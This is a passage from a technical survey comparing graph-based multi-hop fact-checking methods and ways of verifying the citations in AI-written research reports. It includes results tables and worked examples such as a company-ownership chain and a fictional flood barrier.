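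Replacing a description with a name can hide an error. *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim about "a 2017 American black comedy crime film". A program identified the film as *War Dogs* and replaced the description with the title, which deleted the false release year. Jeon and Lee's design should avoid this mistake because it keeps the description as a triple to check. ReflectFact instead has a language model review each step against the overall goal, and removing that review lowered its scores by 2.6 to 3.9 points.

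None of this helps to check "P controls T", because the claim mentions no unnamed entity. Its graph is the single triple (P, controls, T), which has no placeholder to lead the program to A or B.

### Feeding graphs to a language model

The other GraphCheck, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GraphCheck*, uses graphs to help a language model connect facts in a long document. It works in four steps:

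1. A language model extracts triples from the claim and from the document, giving two graphs.
2. A graph neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers.
3. A small extra network converts these lists into a form that the language model can read.
4. The language model receives the converted lists together with the full text of the claim and document, and answers "support" or "unsupport".

The second step starts by giving every entity and relation a list of numbers based on its wording. In each round, an entity's list changes according to the lists of its neighbours:

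$$\mathbf{v}_i^{\,l+1}=\text{UPDATE}\Big(\mathbf{v}_i^{\,l},\sum_{j\in N_i}\text{MESSAGE}(\mathbf{v}_j^{\,l},\mathbf{e}_{ji})\Big)$$

Here **v**<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup> is the list for entity *i* after round *l*, *N<sub>i</sub>* is the set of its neighbours, and **e**<sub>ji</sub> is the list for the relation from *j* to *i*. UPDATE and MESSAGE are small learned networks. Information travels one link per round, so after two rounds the list for T can reflect that P owns A. The program then adds up the lists for all entities to represent the whole graph.

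The team trained the graph network on about 14,000 of MiniCheck's generated examples and left the language model unchanged. The table gives balanced accuracy for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) with and without the graphs. It lists the datasets by document length, longest first.

| Dataset | Without graphs | With graphs |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 53.5 | 62.4 |
| ExpertQA | 54.3 | 60.3 |
| SummEval | 57.6 | 67.3 |
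| AggreFact-XSum | 60.1 | 72.9 |
| SciFact | 85.7 | 89.4 |
| PubHealth | 76.9 | 73.6 |
| COVID-Fact | 69.0 | 71.5 |
| **Average** | **65.3** | **71.1** |

The graphs helped most with long documents. However, the version with graphs had also been trained on thousands of labelled examples, unlike the version without them, so some of the gain may come from that training. MiniCheck, which uses no graph, averaged 68.1 on the same tests. Larger general models scored higher than both MiniCheck and the version with graphs, with 72.9 for OpenAI's o1 and 73.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

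Chen and colleagues do not report results by hop, so their scores don't show whether the system is better at following chains. The quality of the document graph also affects the verdict. In one example, a small model extracting the triples left out the day and the reason for an exam's cancellation, and the checker reached the wrong verdict even though it also had the full text.

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Hop Fact Verification with Structured Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models*, give the graph a larger role. They use a language model only to extract triples and a small graph network to produce the verdict, arguing that language models understand text well but reason poorly. Their language model was Llama 2, and the argument is weaker for current models.

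### Matching a path in an existing graph

Large public knowledge graphs already exist, so a checker can look for a claim in one of them instead of searching through text. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *FACTKG*, wrote about 108,000 claims to test this with DBpedia, a graph of about 100 million triples drawn from Wikipedia. One claim says that a company in Papenburg built the ship AIDAstella. It is true if DBpedia contains some company *x* for which

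$$\text{shipBuilder}(\text{AIDAstella},x)\;\wedge\;\text{location}(x,\text{Papenburg}).$$

The shipbuilder Meyer Werft satisfies both conditions, so a path runs from the ship through its builder to the town. The builder is the bridge entity, whose name does not appear in the claim.

The other four claim types cover a single relation, several relations between named entities, the existence of a relation ("Meyer Werft had a parent company") and negation. The table shows accuracy on single-relation claims, multi-hop claims and the whole test.

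| Checker | Uses the graph | One-hop | Multi-hop | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 69.6 | 70.1 | 65.2 |
| GEAR | Yes | 83.2 | 68.8 | 77.7 |
| PGR (GPT-4o) | Yes | 93.3 | 76.0 | 86.8 |
| DARE (Qwen3-8B) | Yes | 94.4 | 77.3 | 88.1 |

Kim and colleagues adapted GEAR, a graph-based checker, for the dataset. It predicts which relations to follow and how far, then looks for a path that reaches another entity in the claim. If it finds none, it uses a random path as evidence. On multi-hop claims, it did slightly worse than BERT, which was given only the claim. BERT may have used facts learned from Wikipedia, since a similar model trained on biomedical text scored only 57.8.

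The two newer systems work much better, but they still do worst on multi-hop claims. PGR uses a language model to write a short program that queries the graph. In *DARE*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a case where this failed, on the claim that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, where French is one of the languages. The program could not match the word "from" to a valid path in the graph, so the query failed and PGR labelled the true claim false. A failed query doesn't show whether a claim is true, so "unknown" would have been a safer answer.

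To avoid inventing relations, DARE first fetches the graph's triples for each named entity. A language model then picks out the relevant ones, writes arguments for and against the claim, and scores each side. In the Boogaard example, the first round found a birthplace in Canada and scored the two sides 0.55 and 0.45. The gap was too small to decide, so DARE looked up Canada, found that French is a language there, and accepted the claim. Even this success depends on reading "from" as "born in", and a person can be from a country without having been born there.

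**Missing edges.** FactKG has only two labels, so a claim with no matching path counts as refuted. If DBpedia did not record where Meyer Werft is, the true claim about AIDAstella would count as refuted. A negative claim can wrongly pass for the same reason. To label a claim that a ship's builder is not in New York, Kim and colleagues look for a builder with no location link to New York, and a New York builder meets that condition if its link is missing. Their data comes from a 2015 version of DBpedia, so it also lacks anything newer.

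In FactKG, Kim and colleagues supply the DBpedia entities with every test claim, but a checker working on ordinary text would have to find them itself. FactKG's false claims are also unusually easy to tell apart from true ones, because most come from swapping in an entity more than four links away from every entity in the original claim. That method would not produce the mistake the central bank's model made, which was to name a company one link away from the right one.

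The graph does not define some relations, such as control. A path from P through A to T exists whether P's companies hold 55 per cent of T or 45 per cent, but P controls T only if they hold 55 per cent. Path matching can therefore show that P has a stake in T, but showing control requires a calculation like the register check described earlier.

### SCM-GRPO and models that use no graph

In *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write a graph of its own reasoning. Given a claim and its evidence, their system, SCM-GRPO, lists the facts it will use, derives intermediate conclusions from them, and ends with a verdict. It may add a conclusion only if everything that conclusion depends on is already in the graph. For the ownership example, the graph could include the step "A and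 B together own 55 per cent of T", which none of the other systems in this section would write down.

A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote about 10,500 example graphs, and the team discarded 99 that had the wrong verdict or an unsuitable length. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the rest, then improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a score for each. The score rewards a correct verdict and penalises answers that are too long or too short. It also includes a reward for structure:

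$$R_s=\gamma\tanh\!\Big(\frac{|U|-|V|}{\delta}\Big)$$

Here |*U*| is the number of facts from the evidence, |*V*| is the number of conclusions, including the verdict, and *γ* and *δ* are constants. The reward discourages long strings of unsupported conclusions, but it can also discourage useful steps. If an answer lists the four shareholdings and then derives control of A, control of B, the 55 per cent total and control of T, |*U*| − |*V*| is 0. If it goes straight from the shareholdings to the verdict, the difference is 3 and the reward is higher.

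| Model | HoVer, 2 hops | HoVer, 3 | HoVer, 4 | EX-FEVER, 2 | EX-FEVER, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no graph | 56.3 | 57.6 | 48.3 | 65.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to write a graph | 56.4 | 47.2 | 48.4 | 59.7 | 58.4 |
| GPT-3.5, no graph | 72.6 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 73.0 |
| SCM-GRPO | 73.4 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 82.7 | 75.0 |

Telling an untrained model to write a graph lowered its accuracy on average, and the trained version beat GPT-3.5, a much older model, by only 1 to 2 points. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning alone gave 73.3 per cent accuracy, and reinforcement learning raised this to 75.4. Removing the structure reward lowered accuracy by about 1 point, while removing the length reward lowered it by 11. Bu and colleagues did not test a model fine-tuned on the same claims without graphs, so practice with the task could account for much of the improvement.

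Their figures for models without a graph also look low next to those of Zhao and colleagues, who gave general models the correct evidence and asked directly for a verdict. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.7, 73.1 and 68.9 on HoVer's two-, three- and four-hop claims, and Qwen3 scored 76.1, 74.5 and 59.7. HoVer has about equal numbers of each label, so the choice between accuracy and macro-F1 explains little of the difference. The evidence and prompts probably explain more. A small general model in one study did better than the specially trained system in the other.

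Larger models do better still, with large open models and o1 scoring between 83 and 85 on HoVer claims in the tests described earlier. People given the correct evidence judged 90 per cent of a HoVer sample correctly. No one appears to have published results by number of hops for the leading models of late 2026, but the scores so far suggest that a strong model with the right evidence gains little from an explicit graph. A graph can still guide the search for that evidence, and it gives a reader something to inspect.

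### From finished claims to generated text

All the systems above receive a finished claim, but in text written by a language model, the claim first has to be extracted. The usual splitter could lose the connection between the claim's parts, as in the careless split of the Korvan sentence, so a graph checker needs the original sentence.

HoVer's claims also leave out different information than most generated text does. Its writers hid the names but kept every relation, so a checker can read the steps of the chain from the claim itself. A generated report is more likely to name every company and then state only the conclusion, or leave readers to draw it. A checker can use placeholders for missing names, but they don't help it recover a conclusion that the text never states.

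*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) treats a model's medical answer as a set of triples and judges each one using paths in a knowledge graph. This allows multi-hop evidence for a single claim, but it still checks each triple separately.

A checker could test conclusions that span sentences by joining the sentence graphs of a whole text, as suggested earlier for ElementCheck. For ownership, a fixed rule can pick which conclusions to test. On most subjects, a language model would have to propose them, and any it missed would go unchecked.

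## Research reports that combine several sources

Research reports often contain conclusions that no single source states. AI research agents such as ChatGPT Deep Research take a question, search the web and write a long report with citations. People often request these reports because no single page answers their question. For example, an analyst may want to know who controls company T, but the sources may list only the shareholdings.

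The citations save a checker from searching for evidence, but a report can have many of them. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, counted the pairs of a claim and a source cited for it in 100 reports from each of four systems. Perplexity's reports averaged 25 pairs, and those from Alibaba's Qwen averaged 117. When a claim cites several sources, the checker also needs a rule for combining them.

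### Scoring each source separately

Fan and colleagues call their evaluation method DeepResearch-ReportEval. A language model extracts each claim with its citations and judges the claim against each source separately. It gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The report then gets two scores:

$$\text{average support}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i,\qquad \text{strong support rate}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } s_i=1}{m}$$

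Here *m* is the number of pairs and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score of pair *i*.

Suppose a report includes the claim that Korvan designed a structure that protects Veldhaven, and cites two pages for it. According to one page, she designed the Maren Barrier, and according to the other, the Maren Barrier protects Veldhaven. Each page scores 0 when checked separately, because it supports only half of the claim. The claim never counts as fully supported, although the two pages together prove it.

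| What the two cited pages contain | Scores | Average | Pairs with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gives the designer, the other gives the town | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Both give the designer, neither gives the town | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| One states the whole claim, the other is irrelevant | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |

The average is 0 in every row, but the pages prove the claim only in the first and last rows.

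A report could raise its score by leaving out the conclusion. "Korvan designed the Maren Barrier" and "The Maren Barrier protects Veldhaven", each with its own citation, would each score 1. The rule therefore favours reports that list facts over reports that connect them. "P controls T" could even score below 0, because none of the four register entries that support it mentions both P and T, and a strict judge might give every entry −1.

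The effect on real scores depends on how many partial scores come from joint evidence. Fan and colleagues published both averages for each system, which is enough to calculate the share of pairs at each level:

| System | Full support | Partial | None | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% | 0.49 |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% | 0.55 |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% | 0.42 |
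| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% | 0.46 |

OpenAI and Gemini have similar averages, but over a third of Gemini's pairs are partial. The scores don't show whether those sources each supplied half of a proof or were only loosely relevant. The 55 per cent figure is fair if they were only loosely relevant, but it understates how well Gemini's reports are supported if many of them each supplied half of a proof.

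On 120 reports, the model's average support scores differed from those of three human experts by a mean of 0.29 on a scale two points wide. The experts followed the same guidelines as the model, so their agreement with it doesn't show whether the rule treats joint evidence fairly.

### Finding the sources of an uncited sentence

A claim without a citation forms no pair, so it affects neither score. Many conclusions may escape checking this way, because writers often cite the facts and then draw the conclusion in a sentence of its own. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, found that only 62.5 per cent of the checkable claims in the reports they examined had their own citation. Their program looks for the missing sources earlier in the report:

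1. **List the claims.** GPT-5-mini works through the report 20 sentences at a time, with the full text for context.
2. **Sort them.** The model decides whether each claim has its own citation, relies on one elsewhere in the report, needs no source, or has no source that it can find.
3. **Trace back.** For a claim that relies on a citation elsewhere, the model identifies the earlier sentences that the claim depends on, and the program adds their citations.
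4. **Check.** The program fetches the cited pages, selects the most relevant passages, and has the model decide whether they support the claim.

In symbols, the citations to check for sentence *s* are

$$V(s)=C(s)\cup\bigcup_{k\in R(s)}C(k)$$

where *C(s)* is the set of citations attached to *s* and *R(s)* is the set of earlier sentences that *s* depends on. For the Korvan example, this gives:

| Sentence | Own citation | Depends on | Citations to check |
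|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Korvan designed the Maren Barrier. | Page 1 | – | Page 1 |
| 2. The Maren Barrier protects Veldhaven. | Page 2 | – | Page 2 |
| 3. Korvan's work therefore protects Veldhaven. | None | 1 and 2 | Pages 1 and 2 |

In the last row, *R(s)* must contain two sentences. The formula allows this, but the algorithm in the paper's appendix records only one earlier position for each claim. A program built that way would gather page 1 or page 2 for the conclusion, but not both.

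Han and colleagues tested the tracing on 131 uncited claims that the program had already sorted correctly. About 71 per cent of the citations it gathered were right (its precision). A simpler method, which takes every citation within a fixed distance of the claim, found up to 93 per cent of the right citations but also gathered many more wrong ones. The team estimates that tracing lets the program check about 91 per cent of checkable claims, up from 62.5 per cent. These figures come from a small sample, since people had annotated the claims in only two reports.

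If the program gathers the wrong source, the claim will probably fail the check, because that source is unlikely to support it. Tracing errors are therefore more likely to make true claims fail than to make false ones pass.

Gathering both citations also doesn't guarantee that a claim will count as supported. Under the annotation guidelines, the cited document must "clearly and directly" include the claim's core facts. One of the team's examples is the uncited claim that more efficient solar cells will reduce the land that solar farms need. The program traces this claim to a source for the cells' efficiency in laboratories. If that source never mentions land, the claim fails under the guidelines, even though it is a reasonable inference.

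### Allowing joint evidence

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, give their checker a rule that covers the Korvan claim: "Joint evidence may support a claim, but do not infer missing premises." A source that supports only one part of a claim still counts as partial support. The checker returns one verdict on whether the report's own citations support the claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. A page that the checker finds itself can therefore help show that a claim is true, but it doesn't change the verdict on the report's citations.

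The claim passes with both Korvan pages but gets partial support with only the page on the designer. The case is harder if the second page states only that "a tidal gate opened in 1994" protects Veldhaven. The Maren Barrier is a tidal gate that opened in 1994, so a lenient judge might treat the two as the same structure. A strict judge would count the gate's identity as a missing premise, and the instruction doesn't specify which judge is right.

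The claim "P controls T" raises a similar question. The four register entries give the shareholdings, but the conclusion also depends on the rule that control means owning more than half. If the report doesn't cite that rule, one judge could treat it as common knowledge and another as a missing premise.

CompareDR is a benchmark of 40 research tasks and 360 reports from nine systems. It scores reports individually and also compares them in pairs. To compare two reports, a language model first draws a graph of each report's argument, showing which claims support which conclusions. Several claims can support one conclusion, so the graph can record that P's control of T depends on four shareholdings. The model must mark any connection that the report leaves implicit.

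The full system agreed with a human reviewer's preference on 69 of 80 pairs of reports. It did worst on the quality of evidence, agreeing on only 47 pairs. When Wu and colleagues left the source-check results out of the scoring, overall agreement stayed at 69. This may be partly because the system checks only a few claims per report, and one bad citation rarely changes which report is better overall.

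The checks helped in individual cases. A report by Gemini described how one machine removes alcohol from wine, but cited a study of a different technology. The checker detected the mismatch, and the report's evidence score on that point fell from 4 to 3 out of 5. The team also found that the checker sometimes misread publication dates or lowered a score because it couldn't open a source. They did not test the joint-evidence rule separately, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

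### Tracing a claim through intermediate texts

Research agents usually write summaries and notes from their sources before they write a report, and each step can introduce an error. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) checks a claim against these intermediate texts as well as the original sources.

In one example, the final text includes the claim that Company X bought two startups in 2020 to help it expand into healthcare. The first purchase appears in one summary, the second in another, and the healthcare strategy in a third. Only the three summaries together support the claim.

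VeriTrail needs a record of which texts went into each step. It then works backwards from the final text:

1. **Extract the claims.** VeriTrail checks each one separately.
2. **Select evidence.** A language model reads the texts that went into the final one and picks every sentence that strongly implies that the claim, or any part of it, is true or false.
3. **Give a verdict.** The model considers the evidence together and answers "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive".
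4. **Move back a step.** If the claim failed, VeriTrail next checks the inputs of all the texts it has just read, in case it overlooked something. Otherwise, it checks only the inputs of texts that supplied evidence.
5. **Stop.** It stops when it has followed the evidence back to the original sources, when no texts remain to check, or after a set number of failures in a row.

VeriTrail keeps evidence from an original source available at every later step. Suppose an original article describes Company X's healthcare strategy and a summary mentions the two acquisitions. If VeriTrail dropped the article when it moved back to the texts behind the summary, the claim that relies on both would lose half its support.

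Comparing the verdicts from each stage shows where an error probably entered. If a claim passes against the summaries but fails against the articles they summarize, the error probably came from the summaries.

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets to test this. For the first, a model summarised 22 books in stages, and the final summaries yielded 734 claims. The second used Microsoft's GraphRAG, which extracts entities and relationships from documents, then summarises them in several rounds. Its answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles yielded 560 claims. GraphRAG derived each answer from about 114,000 texts, including the passages of the original articles.

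The table gives balanced accuracy and the average cost of checking one claim. VeriTrail and the passage search both used GPT-4o.

| Method | Books | News | Cost, books | Cost, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one failure | 84.6 | 83.0 | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, stops after three in a row | 83.6 | 76.3 | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| Passage search, 15 passages | 76.5 | 74.0 | $0.12 | $0.04 |
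| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 69.0 | 69.4 | Not given | Not given |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given all the sources | 60.8 | 57.6 | $0.38 | $3.37 |
| Human annotators | – | – | $1.65 | $2.41 |

VeriTrail was the most accurate method on both datasets, but it cost many times more than passage search. Using a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced the cost to 9 cents per claim for books and 14 cents for news, and VeriTrail still beat passage search run on the same model. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is out of date, since newer models handle long texts much better.

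The stopping rule matters most for news. Stopping after one failure caught 90 per cent of the unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 24 per cent of the supported ones. Waiting for three failures reduced wrong rejections to 3 per cent but caught only 56 per cent of the unsupported claims.

VeriTrail's lead came from how it selects evidence as well as from tracing. On a sample of the claims, the researchers kept the tracing but replaced the model that selects evidence with an ordinary similarity search. For books, this version did worse than passage search without tracing, so the model's selection of evidence must account for the gain. For news, both tracing and the model's selection helped.

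VeriTrail also failed on some multi-hop claims about books. It rejected a true claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the interconnected stories of three women. The evidence for the connections is subtle and scattered through the book, so a single round of selection is unlikely to find it all. VeriTrail is mainly useful to the people who build these systems, because most readers of a finished report can't see the agent's notes.

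### Where the mistakes enter

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source multi-agent research systems. In each system, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

The team tested each agent against its own inputs, so an agent wasn't blamed for errors it received. They counted four kinds of mistake:

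- stating something that the inputs don't support, which they call hallucination
- relying on input that had no citation
- giving no citation
- citing too few sources to support the sentence.

The last kind applies to joint evidence. If the Korvan claim cited only the page on the designer, it would count as a mistake even though the agent had read both pages. The test evaluates all the supporting passages together, so a sentence passes if it correctly combines two sources and cites both.

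The table shows the percentage of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake, on 20 research questions.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts from one document | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher: summary of one document | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Searcher: summary of several documents | 62.0 | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter | – | 61.6 | – |
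| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Mistakes were much rarer when an agent worked from one document. In MS-Agent, weaker models don't explain this, because the searcher runs on GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the system. Combining documents also creates more chances to lose a citation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 92 per cent of the MS-Agent researcher's mistakes were hallucinations. But the tasks differ in other ways, and no test had the same model summarise both a single document and several.

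Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors that reached the final reports. Citations supported 58.7 per cent of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q, 28.5 per cent in MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent in TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator was responsible for 84.7 per cent of AI-Q's errors, 52.6 per cent of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's.

These shares may overstate the orchestrator's role. The tracing starts at the final report and stops at the first agent found at fault. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the fact's citation, only the orchestrator gets the blame.

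The systems also made different kinds of errors. Hallucinations made up about 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports, compared with 11 per cent in MS-Agent's and 95 per cent in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit uses a small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every role, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Most of the other two systems' errors were faulty or missing citations, so the claims themselves may have been true.

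Two simple changes to AI-Q each raised the share of sentences with adequate citations from about 64.5 to 70 per cent on 50 questions, without lowering the quality of the reports. One gave the orchestrator extracts from single documents instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

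Automated judgements of this kind are imperfect. On 50 sentences, the method chose the same label as human annotators 76 per cent of the time.

### Strict or joint scoring

Scoring each source separately is easier to audit, because a reader can open one page and look for one statement. People also seem to agree more on such judgements. Han and colleagues had two annotators judge whether a cited source supported a claim, and the annotators' agreement was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Metropolitansky and Larson had five people judge claims against whole sets of news articles, and agreement on a similar scale was only 0.49. It rose to 0.68 for claims that none of the five had marked as uncertain. Some of the difference probably comes from the amount of reading, since most of the five had nine or ten articles to search for each claim.

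Strict scoring also guards against invented inferences. Metropolitansky and Larson examined 60 of VeriTrail's errors on each dataset and found that invalid inferences were one of the two main reasons it accepted unsupported claims. In one case, a character called Charlie was eager to reunite with Harry, and the model concluded that Harry was her husband. A judge that has to connect several sources has more chances to make this kind of mistake.

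Strict scoring reveals little about the conclusions readers care about most. Suppose one page says Korvan designed the Maren Barrier, and the other says an older gate protects Veldhaven. The claim that she designed a structure protecting the town no longer follows, but the scores are still 0 and 0. A competent joint judge would accept the claim given the original pair of pages and reject it given this pair. Joint scoring is therefore more informative as well as more lenient, provided the judge reasons well.

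In VeriTrail's results, MiniCheck, which scores each chunk of text separately, was 14 to 16 points less accurate than the version of VeriTrail that stops after one failure. But MiniCheck is also a much smaller model, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of judging evidence together.

A checker could keep most of the benefits of both rules by reporting the result of each separately. It would first score each source on its own. If no source fully supported the claim, it would list what each one contributes, state the inference that joins them, and label the claim "supported jointly". A reader checking the Korvan claim would then need to open two pages and judge whether the inference joining them holds.

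That record would be easier to produce if the agent kept it while writing. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the effort in checking an AI-written report now goes into tracing which passage supports which sentence. They propose that agents store the links between claims and evidence, including evidence that conflicts. For "P controls T", the agent could store the four register entries, the sum of 30 and 25 per cent, and the definition of control it used. The agent might still record a wrong link, so a checker would have to test each one. But a reader who preferred a different definition of control could see which step to change.
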